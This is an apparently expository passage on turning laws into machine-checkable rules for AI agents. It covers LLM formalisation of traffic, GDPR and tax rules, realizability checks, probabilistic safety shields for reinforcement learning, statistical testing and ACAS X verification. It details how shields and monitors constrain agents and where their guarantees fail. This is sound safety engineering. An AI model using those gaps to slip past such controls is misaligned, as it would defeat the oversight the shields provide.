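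Running the code would not reveal most of the mistakes. One translation turned a lane for traffic going straight ahead "or" left into a lane for traffic going straight ahead "and" left. All three methods missed the link between a lane's narrowness and the ban on starting to overtake in it. For phrases about a safe distance, the model tended to write a predicate such as "safe_distance" without defining the distance in metres. That predicate is faithful to the text, but a car can't evaluate it. The rules were also easier to translate than raw legislation in one respect, because the courts had already done much of the interpretation.

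Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had other language models check the translation. One agent wrote samples, each containing a case, a formal rule and a list of facts for an article of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Four other agents scored the case, the rule's form, its logic and its legal accuracy out of 100, and the first agent revised its work until the average exceeded 70. In total, 400 samples passed. The average is a weak test of legal accuracy, because a sample that scored 0 for legal accuracy and 100 on the other three measures would pass with an average of 75.

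People then picked 120 samples with little ambiguity, and a legal expert reviewed them. Even this group contained serious errors. In one case, a medical service examines factory workers, and their employer asks for their anxiety scores and medication details. The regulation lets the medical service process such data for occupational medicine, but this permission doesn't extend to the employer's staff planning. The formal rule was logically valid, but it treated the whole health programme as one unit and left out who was processing the data, so it let the employer use the data as well.

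Another rule treated proof of identity as a condition for having the right to receive one's data, although it is only a step in exercising that right. The method worked best for rights with a short list of conditions, such as the right to move data to another service, and was less reliable for absolute rights and for breaches that involve failing to act. The study can't show how common such errors are, because the reviewers saw only the clearest samples.

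In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the rules that apply in a given traffic situation. They split five Chinese traffic documents into 310 provisions and tagged each with the conditions under which it applies, such as "T-intersection". They then trained a short prompt for each of 227 possible tags so that a small language model could assign the tags itself. The method's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong tags, was 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative.

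Wrong tags can be as harmful as missing ones, because the software retrieves a provision only if the traffic situation has all of the provision's tags. If the model wrongly adds "intersection" to a general ban on overtaking, the software no longer retrieves the ban anywhere else.

The next step turned the retrieved provisions into driving instructions for 896 combinations of conditions. The method scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. These scores measure word overlap with a reference text. "Do not overtake unless the line is broken" and "do not overtake when the line is broken" forbid opposite things but share seven of their eight words, which gives a score of 0.875. A semantic similarity measure gave lower scores, 0.59 and 0.70, but it also compares wording and doesn't test which manoeuvres the rules allow.

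A field test of the monitor provided stronger evidence. It covered 20 self-driving systems at a national competition, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. The monitor flagged 85% of the systems for illegally crossing or straddling lane markings, and experts confirmed its results.

### Testing and proof in tax law

Tax law allows a stricter comparison because people have already worked out the correct answers for many tax returns. Han, Takashima and colleagues (October 2026) describe, in *Law and Order*, a system that translates US tax forms into Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The resulting program has more than 10,000 lines, with a separate function for each calculated box on 26 forms. The system runs the program on completed tax returns, finds the boxes with wrong values, and has a language model rewrite only the functions for those boxes. With GPT-6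 as the language model, the final program calculated every box correctly on accountant-prepared returns that were new to the system.

The paper compares this 100% with the 66% of returns that GPT-6 got right when it calculated the tax directly using web search. Most of the improvement came from writing a program, since GPT-6's program got 95% of returns right for tax year 2025 and 100% for 2024 before any repairs. The 2025 percentages suggest that the two approaches were not tested on the same returns, because they are consistent with test sets of 40 returns for the programs and 50 for the direct answers.

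A perfect test score doesn't prove that the program follows the forms in every case. For 2024, the 51 test returns covered only 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take depending on the input. The researchers also tried to prove that 50 boxes from the programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 each matched a reference program for every possible input.

They succeeded for 43 boxes. For each of the other seven, they found an input that gave different results. Six of the differences came from errors by Claude Opus 5.5, although its programs had got about 98% of boxes right on the test returns. The seventh came from an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the official instructions.

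Tax forms are an easy case for translation into machine-checkable constraints, because the tax authority has already turned the statute into instructions for ordinary taxpayers. But if a form misstated the law, even a perfect translation of the form would repeat the mistake.

### Comparing formalisations by their decisions

Most laws have no reference program to check a formula against, so one alternative is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies this kind of check to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas, and notes that language models add assumptions that the legal text doesn't contain. The check can expose these additions, but it can't find an exception that exists only in court rulings. If courts allowed an exception to the ban on crossing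 a solid line, for example, the written ban would still come back from the translation unchanged.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares several formalisations of the same provision. Suppose two models formalise an exception to the purchasing program's signature rule. The first exempts all orders under a framework contract, and the second exempts them only if the department has budget left. For orders above €10,000, the two rules disagree only when there is a framework contract but no budget left. A solver can find all such situations, and a language model then turns a selection of them into short scenarios for a lawyer to judge.

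In the study, nine models each formalised ten EU provisions, which gave 90 formalisations and 360 pairs covering the same provision. In 304 pairs, the two structures overlapped enough for a useful comparison, and about half of these pairs disagreed on at least one case. Pairs with more structural overlap were no more likely to agree. Vernie and Grabmair point to a similar finding in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026), which tested translations of Dutch environmental law against decision models in real use. Some translations closely matched the structure of the real model but often reached different outcomes. A lawyer who approves a formalisation because its structure looks right may therefore miss important errors.

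One scenario concerned Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI. In it, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' formalisations prohibited the system and four allowed it. The article has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric data and law enforcement. The models that allowed the system treated law enforcement as a separate exception, while the others also required the data to be lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about this clause too, and Vernie and Grabmair take no side. The models were given only the text of the article, without the guidelines and court rulings a lawyer would consult, so their even split doesn't mean that the legal arguments are equally strong.

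In another case, the disagreement came from a mistake by one model, Kimi K2.5. It required two conditions where EU consumer law needs only one, so its formalisation accepted an unfair term in a gym contract. Kimi K2.5 and another model, GLM-5.1, also shared a different error about the same provision. The method can't find shared errors because it looks only for cases on which formalisations differ. It also relies on a language model to decide which parts of two formalisations represent the same concept. The researchers could test whether that model was consistent but not whether it was correct.

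### Who should choose the interpretation

Supporters of formalisation can point to the Article 5 case, where the ambiguity was already in the law. A company selling the system would have relied on one interpretation or the other, perhaps without noticing. Comparing the formalisations reduced a long article to a single question that a lawyer can address. Human clerks also apply unwritten interpretations, which may differ between clerks. A written predicate treats identical inputs the same way and gives the people it affects something specific to challenge.

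The opposing view is that courts should decide such questions. Open terms let judges decide what the law requires case by case, after hearing both sides. An engineer who replaces "effective" with a number decides every case before anyone has argued it. An agent may then apply that number thousands of times before a court sees one case, and most cases will never reach court, since a rejected supplier may not know that the predicate exists. The company also has an interest in the outcome. With the models split four to four, a seller of the biometric system could pick a formalisation that permits the system.

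The strength of the objection depends on who makes the choice and whether others can see it. It is weaker for tax forms, because a public authority writes them and taxpayers can contest its interpretation, and stronger when a company interprets a duty it owes to other people, as with human oversight. Formalisation also exposes hidden choices only if someone writes down the alternatives. The SARC record for Article 14, for example, makes the company's choice of €50,000 look like part of the statute.

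A company can't wait for a court to settle every doubtful term before it runs its software, but it doesn't have to decide every doubtful case in advance. It could keep two or more defensible formalisations of a rule, act automatically where they agree, and send the remaining cases to a lawyer. In the signature example, the lawyer would see only orders above €10,000 under a framework contract from departments with no budget left. The lawyer's decision would not have the authority of a court ruling, but it would concern a real case. If the log also recorded the competing interpretations, a judge could later see what the lawyer had chosen between.

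## Checking a specification before the agent is deployed

Keeping two formalisations of a doubtful rule helps only if an agent can obey each one. A formula can match its legal source exactly and still conflict with another rule, or demand more safety than any agent could achieve in its environment. Developers can find many of these faults before deployment. Some checks need only the rules, some also need a model of the environment, and others need the trained policy.

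### Rules that conflict or never apply

For the investment mandate with ten funds, a constraint solver can test whether any portfolio meets all six rules in a given market regime. At least one does in each regime. But as Yıldız and colleagues point out, no fixed portfolio meets both the bull-market minimum of 40% in equities and the crisis maximum of 30%, so the agent must be able to rebalance.

The agent must also be able to rebalance fast enough when the regime changes. Suppose the client adds a rule that the agent may move at most 5% of the portfolio a day. Each regime's rules still permit some portfolio. But if the market goes from bull to crisis overnight, a fund with 40% in equities needs two days to get down to 30%, and one with 80% needs ten, so the agent breaks a rule on the first day whatever it does. The mandate therefore needs a grace period or a higher turnover limit after a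 change of regime.

A set of rules is satisfiable if some course of events meets them all, and realizable if the agent can meet them all whatever the environment does. The mandate with the turnover limit is satisfiable because the market might never enter a crisis, but it isn't realizable. The purchasing program's rules had the same kind of fault, since a €14,000 order at two in the morning left the program with no permitted action. A realizability check would have found the fault before any order arrived.

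Solvers can also find rules that can never be broken. The mandate has three among its 18 thresholds: the minimum of 0% equities in a crisis, the minimum of 0% commodities in a bull market, and the maximum of 100% bonds in a crisis. These are harmless placeholders, but if a solver flagged a limit that was meant to be 10%, it would reveal a typing error.

Asking the solver for the most extreme behaviour the rules permit is often useful. The mandate has no maximum for commodities, so in a bear market the agent may put 60% of the fund into gold and silver. Yıldız and colleagues deliberately left out the maximum to allow larger defensive holdings under stress, but the figure might surprise a client.

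### When an assumption fails

Realizability depends on what the specification assumes about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that must run after high water and must stay off after methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other, and a controller built on the assumption has no defined behaviour.

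The researchers also wanted the pump to eventually clear any high water. The realizability check failed because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. They had to add the assumption that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring. Without the check, that assumption would have remained implicit in the controller.

Their method repairs the specification while the agent runs. When events violate an assumption, a learning program weakens the assumptions enough to allow those events. A synthesis tool then searches for a strategy that meets the agent's duties in every permitted environment. If none exists, the learning program weakens the duties as well. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The researchers prove that the repaired specification is realizable and fits the observed events.

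In simulations where the assumption failed, an agent with the adaptive shield always followed the repaired rules, and one with a fixed shield built from the original rules never did. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also complied every time, though it earned less reward (−1,018 against −765). In a second test, a submarine game in which oxygen ran out faster than expected, a shield repaired in advance did at least as well as the adaptive one, so the adaptive method is most useful when nobody has foreseen the failure.

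However, a program has no authority to weaken a legal duty, and logic alone can't determine which duty should give way. Letting the pump run despite methane whenever the water is high would also remove the contradiction, but recognizing that this is the wrong repair requires knowledge of mines. A regulated company could run the method on simulated failures before deployment and take each proposed change to the people who approve the rules.

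### The lowest achievable risk

If a rule allows some chance of a breach, checking it requires probabilities. Probabilistic model checking computes the lowest and highest probability of reaching a forbidden state in an MDP under any policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states, which can stand for three stages of a purchase: choosing a supplier, paying a deposit and paying the balance. The forbidden state is a payment to a fraudster. At each of the first two stages, the program can run a check, which removes the risk at that stage, or skip it and take a 10% risk. At the last stage, no check is available and the risk is 10%.

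Let $V(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of fraud from state $s$. It is 1 in the forbidden state, 0 once the purchase is complete, and otherwise

$$V(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

The calculation starts at the last stage, where $V=0.1$, and works backwards. At the second stage, running the check always leads to the last stage, so the risk is 0.1. Skipping it gives $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$. The minimum is 0.1, and the same reasoning gives 0.1 for the first stage. Taking the maximum instead gives 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 for the last, second and first stages, so a program that skips both checks has a 27.1% risk.

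The company can already test the specification with these two numbers. If the rule allowed a 5% risk, training could not produce a compliant policy, and the company would have to change the purchasing process. If it allowed 30%, every policy would comply and the rule would have no effect. At 20%, compliance depends on the policy.

The software repeats the calculation until the values settle if the model has loops. It runs the calculation on the environment paired with the rule's automaton if the rule is about order or timing.

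### From risk values to a shield

A shield uses these values to block actions. The simplest kind allows an action if its risk, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards, is within a fixed limit $\delta$:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\le\delta.$$

The allowed actions then form a mask. With $\delta=0.2$, the shield lets the program skip both the first and second checks, because the risk calculated at each stage is 19%. The total risk of skipping both is 27.1%, which exceeds the limit because each test assumes safe behaviour from then on and leaves out the risk already taken. With ten optional checks, each skip would still pass at 19%, but the total risk of skipping them all would reach 69%.

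Absolute bans are much easier to shield than tolerances. If the limit is zero and the agent can meet it, a shield that allows only actions with zero risk keeps the total at zero and never interferes with a policy that already complies.

For limits above zero, the shield needs memory. One design from Heck and colleagues gives the program an allowance equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable risk, here $0.2-0.1=0.1$. Skipping the first check raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.19 and uses 0.09 of the allowance. The program reaches the second stage with probability 0.9, so skipping the second check would use another $0.9\times0.09=0.081$. That would exceed the allowance, so the shield requires the second check and the total risk stays at 0.19.

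This design can fail when chance determines which situation the program faces. Suppose an order is equally likely to come from the northern or the southern warehouse, and in both the program can take a shortcut that always breaks the rule. Under a 50% limit on the risk of breaking the rule, the program may use the shortcut in one warehouse but not in both. A shield handling a northern order has no information about what the policy would have done with a southern one. If the shield allows the shortcut in both warehouses, the risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the shortcut in either warehouse, it interferes with a compliant policy that uses the shortcut only there. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that is always safe and also leaves every compliant policy alone.

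Their solution is to keep the guarantee and give up some compliant policies. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add choices from the agent's log one at a time and keep each addition only if the worst case stays within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit, an agent that ignored safety had a 24% risk. The results with three shields were:

| Shield | Risk | Share of choices allowed |
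|---|---|---|
| Limit on each step | 24% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 21% |
| Built from the log | 20% | 66% |

The result depends on the order of the log, because an early addition can use up risk that a more useful later one would need. Two companies with the same rule and model could therefore get different shields, so the specification should include the finished shield as well as the limit. The guarantee also assumes that the developers know every transition probability.

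*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the limit on total risk among the steps. A backup policy, trained only for safety, takes over whenever the risk of a proposed action exceeds the limit for its step. According to the paper's theorem, total risk stays within the overall limit if the step limits add up to no more than that limit and the backup policy, used alone from the start, would also stay within it.

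These conditions aren't quite enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose a purchase has an unavoidable 19% risk at the first step and an optional 6% risk at the second, and the company splits a 20% limit into 10% for each. The backup policy takes over at the first step but can't reduce the risk. The shield then allows the optional risk, because 6% is below 10%, and the total risk is $0.19+0.81\times0.06$, or 23.9%, which exceeds the 20% limit. The theorem would hold if the step limits added up to no more than the overall limit minus the backup policy's own risk, which leaves one percentage point here.

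In the experiments, RECREG earned more reward than an earlier shield on all four tasks where both had the exact model. The earlier shield preserves the best policy in theory, but its larger set of actions makes that policy harder to learn. RECREG can also estimate the model as it learns, or work without one. In those modes, the guarantee depends on collecting enough data, so it doesn't cover the start of training. The method also assumes that the danger of an unsafe action shows up within a fixed number of steps.

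### When the probabilities are estimates

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which developers estimate that an action has a 10–30% chance of leading to a breach, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and allows it. The robust shield suits a regulated agent better, but it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range.

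Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build robust shields from simulated data. For an event that never occurred in $n$ samples, their upper limit on its probability is

$$1-(\tau/2)^{1/n},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted chance that the estimated range is wrong. If 1,000 simulated payments to new suppliers included no fraud, a plain estimate of the risk would be zero. With $\tau=5\%$, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.37%. A model contains many probabilities, though, and the guarantee requires all the ranges to be right at once. If 1,000 transitions share the 5%, the upper limit for each unseen event rises to 1.05%.

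Tests of the method covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. With few or moderate numbers of samples, shields based on plain estimates often missed the required level of safety, whereas the robust shields met it. When data was very scarce, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the required level. Samples alone can't show that an unseen transition is impossible, so developers have to know which transitions exist or assume that each one has at least some minimum probability.

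The experiments add little to the proof, since each safety measurement used 15 runs for each of three trained agents. Even 45 runs without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 6%.

### A shield for ordinary training software

Connecting a shield to standard training software used to take a lot of engineering. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that connects shields to Gymnasium, an interface used by many reinforcement-learning programs in Python. The developer supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a threshold. In one example, the property is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 5%. The library calculates the risk of every action once, before training, and then masks or replaces the risky ones.

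In one test, an agent had a 10% chance of slipping on tiles beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept the number of falls into the lava small. An unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

TempestPy tests each action's risk separately, so for thresholds above zero the total risk can exceed the limit, as it did with the two skipped checks. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold, which is true of each action's risk but not of the total. If every action is over the threshold, the library allows the least risky one.

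TempestPy lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models. It generates the model automatically for its own grid worlds, but a company would have to write one for its purchasing process. The company would also need a function that maps each real order to a state in the model. If that function leaves out tax, the shield will look up the wrong state and may allow an order that it should block.

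### Checking the trained policy

After training, the policy is fixed, so the model has no choices left in it and a model checker returns one probability instead of a range. Suppose the purchasing program has learned to skip each check half the time. Its risk is 10% at the last stage and 14.5% at the second, the average of 19% and 10%. At the first stage it is

$$0.5\times(0.1+0.9\times0.145)+0.5\times0.145\approx0.188.$$

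The program therefore meets the 20% limit without a shield, as long as the program doesn't change. Pranger and Könighofer name COOL-MC and MoGym as tools that verify policies using formal models.

If the inputs are continuous, the checker can't go through them one by one. Verifiers for neural networks instead calculate what the network can output over a whole range of inputs. Take a tiny dosing network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, which recommends

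$$\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-0.5)$$

grams of a drug, and a rule that the dose must never exceed 0.6 g. A quick method bounds each part separately. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the dose must lie between −0.5 and 1. That isn't tight enough to prove the rule, because it ignores the fact that both parts depend on the same $x$. Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5 the dose equals $x$, and above it the dose is always 0.5 g, so the rule holds.

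Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Practical verifiers have to rule out most of them in groups. The proof also covers only a single decision. To show that the total dose over a day is safe, developers would have to combine it with a model of how the patient responds. Partial results can still be useful. One method that Pranger and Könighofer cite uses verification to find the regions where the network may be unsafe and activates a shield only there.

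When a policy or its environment is too complex for proof, developers can test it on many runs. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To show with confidence $1-\alpha$ that the rate is below $p$, they need

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs, all without a violation.

| Violation rate to rule out | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
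|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues would require 368 runs instead of 299, because it reserves half the permitted error for a lower limit on the rate. Allowing one violation raises the 299 runs to 473, and the developers must make that choice before they start.

Retraining until a version passes undermines the test. An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. If a company tests 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The company should therefore record every failed test and set a stricter standard for later versions.

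The runs also have to resemble the agent's real work. If all 299 involve last year's suppliers, they are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a new one. If the agent continues to learn after the test, its behavior can change, so the results may no longer apply.

### ACAS X

ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has undergone several of these checks. It issues instructions to pilots to climb, descend or limit vertical speed when another aircraft comes dangerously close. An older system, TCAS, has done this job for decades.

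*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes how the designers of ACAS X derived its logic from a Markov decision process. They divided the possible encounters into a grid of states and used dynamic programming to score each action in each state. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a large negative value. Giving an advisory has a small negative value, so the system gives one only when there is a reason to. In flight, the system interpolates between grid points, applies some further heuristics and chooses the action with the best expected score.

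The ban on near-collisions is a penalty in the reward, not a separate constraint. The best score balances collision risk against unnecessary advisories, and it is calculated on a grid that only approximates continuous flight. Directly proving the finished table safe is infeasible because the table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions and the proof would involve at least half a trillion cases.

Researchers have proved theorems about safe regions for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A safe region is a set of positions and speeds from which following a given advisory always prevents a near-collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of one such theorem: if an encounter starts in the safe region, and the system issues a new advisory only when that advisory is safe in the current state, the aircraft never collide. An advisory issued outside its safe region isn't necessarily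 dangerous, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Others have applied probabilistic verification to the system, according to *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015).

The theorems depend on how pilots respond. For an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the standard assumptions are a delay of five seconds and an acceleration of at least 0.25 g. An aircraft in level flight then needs about 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, or about 15.6 seconds if the pilot takes ten seconds to respond.

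Earlier proofs also assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues instead treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre in ways that increase the risk of collision. They proved that, under stated conditions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. This covers more encounters, but the guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the pilot still has to choose a safe manoeuvre. The proof also needs a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a much more agile one.

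Simulation can include pilots who don't respond as the designers expect. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes European tests that ran the logic on encounters generated from a statistical model. The testers could use a standard pilot model, which responds to advisories in the way the system was designed for, or a "typical" one based on the wider range of responses observed in practice. They also modelled errors in altitude measurements.

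Standards bodies turned the design into requirements for equipment. The European standard, EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018), covers the main version for airliners and a variant for special operations. RTCA, EUROCAE's American counterpart, published a matching standard in the same month. Manufacturers must meet all of the American standard's rules on working with other aircraft's equipment, but they may replace some other requirements if they show equivalent performance.

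The FAA's technical standard for the equipment took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting new applications for the older TCAS II. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, allowed the new system as an additional option in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, and EASA, the European regulator, proposed allowing it in European airspace. Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance* reports that an updated European standard followed in June 2023, with changes that resulted from the first implementations. Public bodies and industry committees therefore made many of the choices that a company with a purchasing agent makes alone.

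Even so, the proofs for ACAS X hold only for a model and its predicates. The same is true of a solver's result on a mandate, a shield's guarantee and a series of clean test runs. None of them shows that the model matches the world or that the predicates match the law. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although both had received instructions from TCAS. A theorem that assumes pilots follow the system's advice doesn't cover cases where they don't. The theorem's definition of a near-collision also allows two aircraft to pass 110 feet apart vertically, which no air traffic authority would accept as normal separation.
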